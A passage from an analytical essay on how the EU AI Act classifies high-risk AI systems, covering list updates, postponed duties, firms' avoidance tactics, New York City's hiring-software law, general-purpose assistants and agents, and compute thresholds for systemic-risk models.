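The calculation also assumes that updates take effect at once. If a year passes between collecting the evidence and applying the new entries, every update is a year out of date when it takes effect. This adds €20 million a year to the cost, however often the updates come, and €80 million if technology moves four times as fast. At the higher speed, cutting the delay from a year to six months would save €40 million a year, far more than legislators could save by switching from yearly updates to the ideal interval.

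Real lists probably do not go out of date this smoothly. A list may work well for years and then miss a whole class of products within months, as happened when ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations on the Act. Reviews triggered by important changes would suit that pattern better than reviews on fixed dates. An update may also fail to bring the error rate back down. As long as the Commission cannot add an area, mistakes about companion chatbots will accumulate however often it amends the list.

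### How tests fall behind

A general test does not need its wording updated as technology changes. Meyers gives the example of the duties for high-risk systems, which use terms such as "appropriate". As better safeguards become technically and commercially feasible, these duties can become more demanding without an amendment. The term "significant risk" could work the same way in classification.

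The wording of a test stays up to date as technology changes, but a provider also needs to know what an authority will decide. It has to wait for guidance or a ruling to find out, so the information it needs to follow the test lags behind the technology.

When technology changes quickly, precedents may never catch up. If an authority spends two years on a case about a chatbot that only converses, its decision may be little help in classifying an agent that also manages its user's money. Providers of such agents must then wait for another case. Precedents are more useful for products that change slowly, such as lifts, but those products are also easy to list.

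Several regulators may also have to agree. According to Meyers, experience with the GDPR shows that procedures for coordinating national authorities can be slow to produce consistent answers and do not always keep up, especially where technology changes quickly. A general test of AI risk would probably have the same problem, since countries have assigned enforcement of the AI Act to different kinds of authority.

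### Late guidelines and postponed duties

The AI Act has had a similar problem with its list. It required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, six months before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The Commission missed the date. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission wanted more time to consider comments from businesses and others. It published a draft on 19 May, one day before the annual review, which still described the guidelines as in preparation.

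Technical standards were even later. According to the European Parliament note, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

By then, more than 110 European businesses had joined others in lobbying for a two-year pause, largely because guidance and technical standards were missing. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the duties only after it had confirmed that enough support was available. The duties for listed uses would have begun six months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 December 2027. This trigger worked like a standard, since firms would have had to guess when the Commission would consider the support sufficient. Legislators preferred a rule and fixed the dates at 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, delays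 of 16 and 12 months. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed uses would have begun.

The postponement also affects some products after those dates. The high-risk duties generally do not apply to a system already on the market when they start unless its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before the date can keep selling the same model without meeting the duties. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years if its provider left the design alone. Software firms rarely do that, but the exemption gives them a reason to put off improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

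Critics of lists can point out that the Commission proposed the first version of Annex III in 2021 and that no provider will have to comply with its duties until more than six years later. In that time, chat assistants went from a curiosity to a product with hundreds of millions of users, and the list has never had an entry for AI companions. If a general test had been in force since 2024, authorities could at least have applied it to companions.

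The same events can support the opposite conclusion, that even a list needed interpretation before firms could use it and that a vaguer law would have needed more. Firms asked for guidelines on entries that already named specific uses. Borak (2026) reports in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that when the consultation on the draft guidelines closed in July, business groups still complained of legal uncertainty and feared that the Commission's interpretation would make too many systems high-risk.

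The official reasons for the postponement support the second reading. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, the causes were late technical standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. Of these, only the guidelines on classification concern the list. The technical standards concern the duties, and a law with a general test of risk would also have needed standards and authorities. The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants could tell from the 2024 text that its product was high-risk. But in August 2026, the original deadline for compliance, there was still no officially published technical standard on how accurate the tool had to be.

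## How firms can avoid the high-risk category

The high-risk duties begin in December 2027 for providers of listed systems, and some will use the time until then to change their products so that the duties never apply. Lawmakers should welcome changes that make a product less dangerous, because these serve the law's purpose more cheaply than compliance would. But a firm can also avoid the duties by only rearranging the same functions or describing them differently, which makes no one safer.

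One of the European Commission's examples on biometrics shows how a provider can take a system out of a high-risk entry by changing what the system does. A border gate counts as remote biometric identification if it searches for a traveller's face in a criminal database, but not if it only compares the face with the photo in the traveller's passport. If the provider removes the database search, the gate no longer falls under the entry for remote biometric identification, and it can no longer mistake an innocent traveller for a wanted person.

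Other redesigns only partly reduce the risk. Under the draft guidelines, camera software that tracks someone by their red scarf does not use biometric data. A provider that switches from faces to clothing therefore avoids the high-risk entry for biometrics. But the police can still follow a suspect through a station, and they may follow the wrong person in a similar scarf.

A practical test is whether the change affects the people the system helps to make decisions about. Hiding a hiring tool's scores fails this test if the tool still lists the same applicants in the same order. The firm's motive is a poor guide, because removing a database search protects travellers equally well whether the provider does it purely to save money or on principle.

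### Splitting a system into exempt parts

A provider might sell the extraction, matching and sorting stages of its applicant-ranking tool as three products, hoping that the filter exempts the extraction product. Paragraph 75 of the draft guidelines prevents this by treating the parts as one system if their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision".

This works well against a provider that advertises the three products together, but it brings a standard back into the list. Under paragraph 76, someone has to judge whether a part is "genuinely separable" and whether it influences individual cases. Suppose one firm sells a CV extractor to payroll departments, archives and recruiters, and an unrelated firm sells a ranking program that uses the extractor's forms. The extractor looks separable because it works on its own, but it may still influence individual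 cases. If its form has no field for the reason behind a career break, the ranking program receives only an unexplained gap and may rank the applicant lower.

If an authority reads Annex III strictly, almost anything that supplies data to a ranking program is high-risk. A looser reading would let a provider avoid that category by selling its modules through two companies. The provider of a program that extracts such data can't tell from Annex III alone which reading an authority will adopt.

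### Adding a human reviewer

A provider might also try to avoid the high-risk category by having a recruiter approve each ranking. A rule in paragraph 70 of the draft guidelines blocks this, because a recruiter who clicks "approve" does not change what the ranking is for.

The reviewer also matters when the provider relies on the filter, because under paragraph 71 human involvement counts as evidence of what the system does. The condition on past decisions also requires "proper" human review, which the European Commission interprets as meaningful and comprehensive. Suppose a benefits office uses software to flag unusual decisions, and one official reviews 200 flags in an eight-hour day, or one every 2.4 minutes. That may be enough time to check for a missing signature but far too little to assess a disputed disability. Because "proper" is a standard, an authority would have to look at the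 files to decide whether the review met it.

The provider has to classify the system before any reviewer starts work. It can describe a thorough review in its instructions, but an understaffed deployer may not carry it out. If the system is exempt, the Act does not require deployers to follow the instructions. The countermeasure therefore works better against a provider that designs a token review than against one that describes a proper review and sells to customers who skip it.

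### Calling an evaluation preparatory

Paragraph 108 of the draft guidelines distinguishes general information from a view about a particular case. This distinction is close to a rule, because an outsider can tell which one an output contains by reading it. Under paragraph 107, however, the decisive factor is the task's role in the process and how close it comes to the final human decision, which is a matter of degree.

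Searching a benefit claimant's file for passages about income normally counts as preparation. If a program shows only the passages that conflict with what the claimant declared, it still makes no recommendation, but the official starts with reasons to refuse the claim. The provider would have to judge whether that selection affects the substance of the decision.

The profiling override often makes this judgement unnecessary, because a program that uses personal data to evaluate the claimant's reliability stays high-risk no matter how early in the process it runs.

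The Commission also anticipates outsourcing. Several entries cover systems used by authorities or on their behalf, so a police force can't take a profiling tool off the list by having a contractor run it. A contractor acts on the authority's behalf if the authority has delegated the activity or asked for support in a specific case. Contracts and requests leave records, so this is easier to check than whether a system influenced a decision. But a company that scanned footage on its own initiative and then offered the results to the police might avoid the high-risk category, because the entries don't cover voluntary action.

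### Reclassification and fines

If an authority has sufficient reason to doubt that an exempt system deserves its exemption, it must evaluate the classification. The procedure, in the European Commission's *Article 80* text, has several steps:

1. The authority applies the filter's conditions and the Commission's guidelines.
2. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to meet the high-risk duties and may set a deadline.
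3. If the system is in use in other member states, it informs the Commission and those states, and the provider must correct every copy it has sold in the EU.
4. If the provider misses the deadline, the authority can fine it and restrict the product.

The authority can also fine a provider for the original misclassification, but only if the provider misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time pays no fine. A provider that redesigned its product solely to avoid the duties also pays no fine if the redesign qualifies for the exemption, because it has not misclassified the system.

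The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are expected to follow the non-binding guidelines, and Secure Privacy advises firms that depart from them to keep a written record of their reasons. Since the Act's classification provisions do not apply until December 2027, no authority has yet shown how it will distinguish circumvention from an honest mistake.

That distinction greatly affects deterrence. Suppose complying costs €250,000, relabelling a product costs €20,000 in legal advice, and authorities detect 5% of relabelled products. If firms that are caught only have to comply, relabelling costs €32,500 on average (€20,000 plus 5% of €250,000). To make relabelling as expensive as complying, authorities would have to impose a fine of €4.35 million on top of the cost of compliance. If they could prove intent in only half of the cases they detected, the fine would have to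 be €8.7 million.

Some firms could not be fined that much. The European Union's 2026 amendments limit many fines for small mid-cap companies, which are slightly larger than small and medium-sized ones, to a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. If the usual ceiling of €15 million or 3% applies to misclassification, such a company with a turnover of €100 million would risk at most €3 million. Authorities could compensate for the lower fine by detecting just over 7% of relabelled products instead of 5%, or about 13% if they could prove intent only half the time. These calculations leave out lost customers and the extra cost of rebuilding a finished product, which would both further discourage relabelling.

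When the same company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the EU's AI Office, rather than a national authority, usually enforces the Act. A national authority that suspects such a provider can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must reply within four months saying whether it will. The AI Office has to publish its findings of non-compliance and name the provider, so other firms could gradually learn from its decisions how much influence counts as material.

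Article 80 has a significant gap because it covers only systems that the provider has exempted through the filter. A provider that claims its product has no listed use need not write an assessment or register the product. An authority could still investigate under its general powers, but it would first have to find the product. A provider with a weak case for the exemption therefore has a reason to claim that its product has no listed use. The provider of a general assistant might do this with a disclaimer.

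### New York City's test of human discretion

New York City has regulated hiring software since July 2023 under Local Law 144. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page explains that employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The law applies to software that "substantially assists or replaces" an employer's discretion, and the department's rules define this as any of the following:

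- The employer relies solely on the software's score, ranking or similar output.
- The employer gives that output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses that output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a human decision.

The second condition is easy to avoid. If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40%, the interview 30% and work experience 30%, the law covers the tool. If the employer changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, the score no longer has the largest weight, and the tool is outside the definition unless the employer uses it to overrule other conclusions. Most applicants would get the same result as before. The EU's approach to human reviewers prevents this, because the weight an employer gives to a ranking does not change what the provider designed the tool to do.

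*Null Compliance* (2024) points out that two employers using identical software could have different duties, depending on how each organises its hiring. About five months after enforcement began, 155 students acting as job seekers for the study looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the students were taking an undergraduate course at Cornell University, and the researchers drew up the list of employers.

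### What a missing audit can mean

These figures look like widespread evasion, but they can't prove it, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered. The 18 audits are compatible with very different rates of compliance:

| Employers the law covered | Share of them that posted an audit |
|---|---|
| 18 | 100% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 200 | 9% |
| 391 | 5% |

The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. They list seven possible explanations. The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have kept its audit private. It may also have sent its notices by email or post, or put the documents where job seekers are unlikely to look.

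An employer that decided it was not covered may have been right, mistaken or dishonest. If it reduced the software's role after the law passed, it might have fallen outside the definition because it really changed how it hires. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know which tools employers bought and how they weighted the results before and after July 2023. If a cluster of employers suddenly began giving the software's scores slightly less weight than interviews, that would be good evidence of avoidance, especially if they kept choosing the same candidates.

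Employers had a motive to avoid the law. It sets no limit on bias, but a bad audit could help a rejected applicant sue under other discrimination laws. *Null Compliance* puts the highest possible penalty for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. American regulators commonly compare the rates at which employers select different groups. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.75, below the usual warning level of 0.8. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided not to post them.

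Later evidence concerns the city's enforcement more than employers' conduct. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible ones. The department received only two complaints in two years, according to a software vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. When the auditors made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, staff directed only three correctly.

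The same article describes the 32 checks as reviews of audits that the companies had already posted. If that is right, the 17 possible problems show that the department missed mistakes by employers that accepted that the law applied to them, but they are not evidence about the much larger number that posted no audit. Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 public audit reports by November 2024, but they were looking for every report rather than checking a fixed group of employers. The increase from 18 therefore does not show that compliance improved.

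Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. More inspections would help, but the city could also require every large employer to state whether it uses hiring software and, if so, why the law does not cover it, which would give inspectors a specific claim to check. The EU's registration duty requires a similar statement from providers that use the filter. Providers that deny having a listed use need not register, so researchers who study the Act after 2027 may find a missing entry as hard to interpret as the Cornell students found a missing audit.

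### Avoiding rules and influencing standards

In 1999 the legal scholar David Weisbach used the long history of tax avoidance to argue that bright lines are less reliable than they look. People who write tax rules concentrate on common transactions and give little thought to rare ones. If the rules happen to tax a rare transaction lightly, advisers recommend it to their clients and it becomes common. This weakens Kaplow's case for writing rules about frequent conduct, because rules can change which conduct is frequent. Few firms would sell CV software in three pieces if the law did not exempt one of them, or stop training a model slightly below a particular amount of computing power if the law did not set a threshold there.

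Weisbach proposes adding a general anti-avoidance standard, which lets the authorities disregard an arrangement that satisfies a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. Advisers then have less reason to search for gaps, since finding one no longer guarantees a saving. The Commission's approach to split systems works similarly. Some of the burden falls on honest firms, such as the provider of the CV extractor, which have to wonder whether an authority will see an ordinary design as a trick. Weisbach gives a good reason to expect less avoidance under such a standard, but does not measure how much less.

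Standards also have a weakness, which Weisbach later analysed with Kotowski and Zeckhauser. In their model, a regulator wants banks to hold more capital only if the cost to them is low enough, but only the banks know that cost. The regulator must set one requirement for all banks, either in advance or after seeing how much capital they choose to hold.

When there are many small banks, it can work well for a regulator to watch them before writing a rule. In one of Kotowski and colleagues' examples, with the figures multiplied by 100, extra capital at one bank is worth 50 to society. It costs some banks 10 and others 100, and a bank that changes its mind later pays another 5. The regulator has no idea what share of the banks have low costs. If it has to write a rule in advance, its best choice is to leave the requirement low, which gains nothing. If it watches first, it gains an average of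 7.6 per bank after subtracting the cost of later changes. Each bank is too small to distort what the regulator concludes.

Under a standard, a bank that dominates the market can hold little capital and rely on the regulator not to insist on more if changing course later would be very expensive. A rule prevents this because the regulator commits itself before the bank acts. The standard can still be the better choice with a single large bank if the cost of changing course is moderate.

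Something similar could happen under the AI Act's filter. Suppose a large provider calls its applicant-ranking tool preparatory, and 10,000 employers install it before any authority objects. Reclassifying the tool would disrupt hiring at all of them, so the authority might accept a small change to the product instead, which would in effect relax the test for everyone. A start-up with 12 customers would not have this influence. The comparison is loose because the model is about how much care firms must take rather than whether a law covers them.

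The model also can't show whether avoiding rules or influencing standards does more harm. Kotowski and colleagues assume that the regulator pursues the public interest and enforces rules perfectly, and perfect enforcement excludes the avoidance that Weisbach described. Rules are immune to strategic behaviour in their model only because nobody can influence the regulator before it writes them, but real firms lobby over what goes on a list.

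Some suggest combining rules and standards, with a rule that first narrows the options and a standard that decides among the rest. The EU AI Act's filter already works partly this way. A large provider may be able to influence how "preparatory" is interpreted, but its tool for ranking applicants would still be high-risk because it profiles them.

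## General-purpose systems under a list of uses

A provider that calls its ranking tool preparatory at least has to say that the tool handles job applications. The provider of a general assistant can describe its purpose as helping with any task and never mention hiring, visas or credit. An authority that compares this purpose with Annex III could conclude that the assistant has none of the 25 listed uses, because the provider named none. Applicants whom a recruiter screens with the assistant would then lose the Act's protection. The authority could also conclude that the assistant has all 25 uses, because "any task" includes them, and the full set of duties would then apply to a product that most people may use to draft emails.

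### From the Council's text to Article 25

National governments at first wanted to leave general-purpose systems out of the Act. Under their compromise text of November 2021, selling such a system would not by itself have brought it under the Act, and anyone who used it for a regulated purpose would have counted as its provider. In December 2022, however, their negotiating position in the Council applied the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that people might use for a high-risk purpose, and left the Commission to adapt those requirements later.

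A provider could avoid this by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it failed if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. If the provider later learned of misuse, it had to take steps to stop it. Few providers might have been able to use this exception, because the provider of any popular assistant has reason to expect that some recruiters will use it to assess CVs.

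In the final Act, negotiators added a separate chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament note. For general-purpose systems, they went back to holding users responsible for how they use them. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who modifies the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

This works well for a software firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's assistant. It is harder to apply to a recruiter who pastes twenty CVs into a chat window, because the recruiter has not changed the code or the instructions and sales materials that the intended purpose depends on. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) takes the view that the user of a multi-purpose system sets its purpose and may therefore become its provider. The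 European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should explain when a use counts as a modification.

The original provider normally has to help the new one by supplying information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The statement that keeps an assistant out of the high-risk category can therefore also leave the recruiter's employer without the documents it needs to comply.

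### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

The Commission knew that the concept of intended purpose was causing trouble. Its 2025 consultation asked how the concept applies to general-purpose systems, as AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk* records. The European Commission gives its answer in paragraph 12 of the May 2026 draft, which an authority could apply in four steps:

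1. It reads everything the provider has written about the system, including contracts, terms of service and usage policies as well as instructions and advertising.
2. If these materials present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions", it checks whether they consistently limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses.
3. If they do not, it treats the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, so the system is high-risk. This applies "in particular" where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.
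4. It disregards a bare disclaimer if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the uses that the disclaimer excludes. Limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials.

| What the provider's materials contain | Probable result under paragraph 12 |
|---|---|
| "Help with any task at work" and no limits | High-risk |
| Terms of service that forbid hiring decisions, and a website that shows a recruiter comparing candidates | High-risk |
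| A description of a writing aid, with no broader claims | Not high-risk |
| "Help with most tasks at work", with the same specific exclusion of all listed uses in every document | Not high-risk, even if the assistant still ranks candidates when someone asks |

DLA Piper describes the effect as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. The first part of the test is close to a rule, because an official can easily see whether a provider has excluded anything. The second part, whether the limits are concrete and coherent enough, is a matter of degree. The paragraph may affect many products, since according to DLA Piper, providers of general-purpose systems often advertise them for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. Smith (2026), in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, notes that this differs from what some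 people had assumed about general assistants.

The last row of the table shows a weakness in paragraph 12. Because the paragraph is mainly about documents, a provider could exclude hiring in all its documents without changing the product, which would leave applicants no safer. The Council's 2022 text was stricter because it required providers to act on misuse they learned of.

### Reading paragraph 12 with paragraph 77

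Under paragraph 77 of the European Commission draft, classification depends on the system's purpose "as defined by the provider". If that purpose does not include a listed use, the system cannot be high-risk under Annex III. The checklist in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* likewise refers to the purpose the provider specifies. Paragraph 12 seems to contradict this by attributing to providers a purpose they never stated.

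The two paragraphs can mostly be reconciled. Paragraph 77 establishes whose purpose counts, while paragraph 12 explains how to interpret a provider's very broad description of its purpose. A firm that advertises help with any task has defined a purpose that includes ranking applicants, even if nobody at the firm thought about that use. Paragraph 72 supports this reading, because it requires a provider to consider a listed use even when that use is only one of several purposes.

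Foreseeability is harder to fit in. The draft distinguishes intended use from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition falls outside the intended purpose. Yet under paragraph 12, a use's foreseeability helps to bring it inside. A provider whose website says only "Chat with our assistant" can foresee that recruiters will use the assistant, but it has made no broad claim that an authority could interpret. If foreseeability were enough, hardly any misuse of a general assistant would remain outside its intended purpose. The paragraphs are consistent only if foreseeability confirms what a broad description means and cannot replace one, but the words "in particular" leave it unclear whether foreseeability is limited in this way.

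Other parts of the draft suggest that capability alone is not enough. Software for comparing tenders does not become high-risk just because it is "theoretically capable" of evaluating a self-employed person. Paragraph 437 applies the election entry only to systems whose purpose is to influence voters. But the same paragraph exempts general-purpose systems that "offer sufficient safeguards", such as a chatbot that declines to give voting advice or provides only neutral facts about an election.

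*Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), by EPD, a civil society organisation that works on democracy, infers that a general chatbot without such a safeguard could count as a voter advice tool. EPD welcomes this but wants the Commission to state it as a clear rule and explain which safeguards are enough. The election example relies on how the chatbot behaves, which is better evidence than its terms of service because an official can test a refusal by typing a question, and the refusal itself protects voters.

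The Act gives some support to both sides. Article 25(1)(c) refers to general-purpose systems that are not high-risk, while Article 75, in its 2024 version, dealt with general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for a high-risk purpose and that may breach the Act's requirements. Legislators therefore expected some general-purpose systems to be high-risk and others not to be. Paragraph 12 is compatible with both provisions, but the Court of Justice could reject it on the ground that a provider that doesn't mention hiring has not specified it as a use.

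### Responses to the draft

BSA, a trade association for business software companies, argues in its response, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose systems. It wants limits in contracts and product documents to count, and asks for examples of what is sufficient. It argues that providers may not be able to see or control what their customers do, and that any customer who chooses a high-risk use should become the provider under Article 25(1)(c).

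In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas, a member of the Act's Advisory Forum, defends the paragraph, arguing that it covers only systems that a provider sells as able to do anything without genuinely limiting them. Companies already train their assistants to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, so they can exclude other uses too. On this view, a provider can meet the requirements for the high-risk parts, treat the whole system as high-risk, or build a version that actually excludes the high-risk uses.

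BSA overstates its case, because a provider can stay outside the category by limiting its product consistently. But this is harder than the comparison with bombs suggests. Very few people have a good reason to ask for bomb-making instructions, whereas whether a request about a CV falls under the list depends on who makes it and why. The European Commission puts software that helps candidates tailor their CVs outside the list, and software that scores CVs for recruiters inside it. An assistant that refused to judge any CV would turn away job seekers, and one that helped job seekers could be fooled by a recruiter posing as a job seeker. The assistant would also have to distinguish copying qualifications into a table, which may be exempt, from deciding whose are best. Such limits would still stop many ordinary recruiters, who ask openly which five people to interview.

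Complying only for the high-risk parts is also not simple, because paragraph 12 classifies the system as a whole. To limit the duties to hiring, a provider would probably have to sell a separate hiring product and exclude hiring from the general assistant. Otherwise, on a literal reading, a firm that used the assistant only for translation would be the deployer of a high-risk system and would have to keep logs and assign staff to oversight.

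Many small developers build narrow products on general-purpose models. In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), ACT, an association that represents small developers, asks the Commission to confirm that such a product does not become high-risk because of what the underlying model could do. Paragraph 12 already suggests this for a recipe app whose documents describe only recipes. ACT also wants assurance that ordinary configuration and fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own material) will not unexpectedly turn a customer into a provider.

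The Commission had apparently not published a final text by early December 2026, so it is not yet clear whether any of these responses will change paragraph 12.

### The recruiter and the general assistant

The result for the recruiter with twenty CVs depends on documents the recruiter has probably never read. If the provider sells the assistant without limits on its use, paragraph 12 makes it high-risk from launch, and the recruiter's employer is an ordinary deployer. If the provider has consistently excluded hiring, the assistant is not high-risk, and the employer may become the provider under Article 25(1)(c). The employer would then need technical documentation and a conformity assessment for a system whose training data it has never seen.

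Economists who study accident law often ask who can prevent a harm most cheaply. Here neither party has all the information:

| What someone would need to know | The assistant's provider | The recruiter's employer |
|---|---|---|
| How developers trained and tested the assistant | Usually knows | Does not know |
| Whether it tends to rank some groups lower | Can test it on thousands of CVs | Cannot tell from twenty |
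| Whether someone is using it to choose interviewees | May know in general from usage data | Knows, if it supervises its recruiters |
| What the job requires | Knows only what the recruiter types | Knows |
| Whether anyone reads the other fifteen CVs | Does not know | Can find out easily |

Suppose a thorough test of how fairly the assistant ranks applicants costs the provider €400,000, while each employer could run a rougher one for €5,000. The provider's test is cheaper if more than 80 employers use the assistant this way. For 20,000 employers, separate tests would cost €100 million. The provider could hardly check each employer's instructions and human review, but employers can do this themselves for €200 each, or €4 million in total. The cheapest arrangement, at €4.4 million, is for the provider to test the assistant and for each employer to check its own use.

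The Act divides duties between the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system in roughly this way. Paragraph 12 therefore gives the better result for a common use like hiring. Article 25(1)(c) would give both jobs to each employer. This would cost €104 million in total if every employer complied, and many presumably would not know they had to. Article 25(1)(c) makes more sense for rare uses. If only 50 employers used the assistant to choose interviewees, their separate tests would together cost €250,000, less than the provider's single test.

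These figures are based on the provider taking on the duties. It may prefer to state in its documents that the assistant is not for use in hiring, which costs it little and moves the whole burden to employers. Applicants would benefit more if the Commission accepted such an exclusion only when the assistant also refused obvious requests to rank them.

### Agents that act across a user's accounts

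A personal agent that can read someone's email, search the web and make bookings also has no fixed use, and it chooses many of its own steps. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to find a new sales assistant. The agent searches job sites for candidates, sorts their CVs into folders, picks three and schedules interviews. The European Commission draft gives scheduling interviews and organising CVs as examples of exempt tasks, but classifies finding and shortlisting candidates as high-risk.

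The draft treats linked actions as one system, as it does the parts of a split product, but it is inconsistent about when to do so. Paragraph 75 requires that the actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Paragraph 90 sets no such condition for agents, so read alone it would deny the exemption to a scheduling function in any agent, even one that does no recruiting. Paragraph 90 also cites paragraph 72, which concerns natural persons. The intended reference was probably paragraph 75, and the final version could correct this.

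A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons takes the draft to mean that classification must reflect the combined impact of such systems "as deployed". But paragraph 78 requires a provider to classify its system before launch, when the agent has not yet acted for anyone. If the shop owner asks the agent only to clear the inbox, and it archives a job application because the applicant wants too much money, it has filtered an applicant though nobody intended it to recruit. Article 25(1)(c) is a poor fit because the shop owner has not obviously modified the agent's purpose. Paragraph 12 would cover the agent if its provider had advertised it for everything.

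Even a household errand can come close to a listed high-risk use. The Commission classifies a platform as high-risk if it ranks self-employed service providers for consumers, because the ranking affects the providers' livelihoods. An agent that chooses a plumber for its user does something similar, and if millions of people use the same agent, its choices could determine which plumbers get work. The Commission's treatment of tenders suggests a distinction between comparing offers and evaluating people. An agent would be comparing offers if it picked the lowest of five quotes, but evaluating people if it judged the plumbers' reliability from reviews. Few users would notice the difference, and the agent might do both in a single errand.

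An agent with access to a company's mailbox and job advertisement can detect much more easily than a chat assistant whether it is being used by the employer or the applicant. Its provider could therefore make it stop and hand the task to a person when the task becomes a listed use.

### A case-by-case test for a product with no fixed use

A general test of risk would avoid some of these difficulties because it would apply whether or not the provider had mentioned hiring. It could also cover uses missing from Annex III, such as confiding in a general assistant every night as if it were a companion chatbot.

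A general test would make the provider's job harder before launch. With a closed list, the provider has 25 uses to assess or exclude, apart from the product rules. Testing them all at €400,000 each would cost €10 million, which a large company could afford but most start-ups could not. Under a general test, nobody could give the provider a complete list. If people put its assistant to 5,000 different uses, testing each at the same price would cost €2 billion, and customers would soon find more. The provider would have to select the uses that looked common or dangerous, in effect writing its own list without a legislature's approval.

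Lawmakers could instead ask deployers to classify their own uses. American federal agencies already do this under memorandum M-25-21, regardless of how the provider describes the system, but they have AI officers and a budget office to supervise them. A five-person company has neither, and its recruiter may not realise that pasting CVs into a chat window requires a legal assessment.

People who use an assistant at home are not deployers under the AI Act, and it would be unreasonable to expect someone in distress to assess the risk of a conversation. If the provider has not foreseen the use, an authority can judge it only after something has gone wrong, with the hindsight bias that Korobkin describes. Legislators could shorten the delay by requiring providers to reassess a system when they learn that a risky use has become common, much as the Council's 2022 text required them to act on misuse.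 But to detect such uses, a provider would have to analyse what people tell its assistant, including their most private conversations.

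## Classifying models by computing power or capability

A law could avoid much of this guesswork about uses by classifying the model inside an assistant, or the company that developed it. The developer knows how much computing power it used for training and can test what the model can do before any recruiter gives it a CV. The AI Act takes this approach in its chapter on general-purpose AI models, which puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk".

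Systemic risk is a separate legal category from high-risk. The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks to the EU as a whole, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission says these risks include threats to safety, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control over the model. A hiring tool built on a small model is high-risk even though its model poses no systemic risk. A companion chatbot built on one of the most advanced models is probably not high-risk, but the model's provider still has the systemic-risk duties. A companion chatbot built on a small model falls outside both categories.

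Legislators had to choose between a rule and a standard here too, and they used both.

### A standard with a number attached

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* text, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with appropriate technical tools. Artificialintelligenceact.eu defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. This standard changes with the technology, since a model that led the field in 2024 may be unremarkable in 2026. It is also vague. Read literally, it covers only models as good as the best, and it does not specify which abilities to compare.

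Article 51 therefore adds a presumption. If a provider uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) to train a model, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The procedure, mostly in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* text, works as follows:

1. The provider checks whether its model is general-purpose at all. The Commission's rough test is more than 10^23 training operations and the ability to generate language, images or video.
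2. If training passes 10^25 operations, or the provider learns that it will, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. It must include its estimate of the computing power and explain its method, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.
3. The provider may argue in the notification that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
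4. If the arguments do not convince the Commission, the model stays in the category.
5. The Commission can also designate a model that the provider has not notified, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.
6. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.
7. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk and keeps it up to date.

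The presumption resembles the filter for high-risk systems, except that a provider cannot exempt its own model and must persuade the Commission to do so. In 2023, Parliament wanted a similar advance review for the filter. Such a review is easier to run for a few dozen models than for thousands of hiring tools and visa programs.

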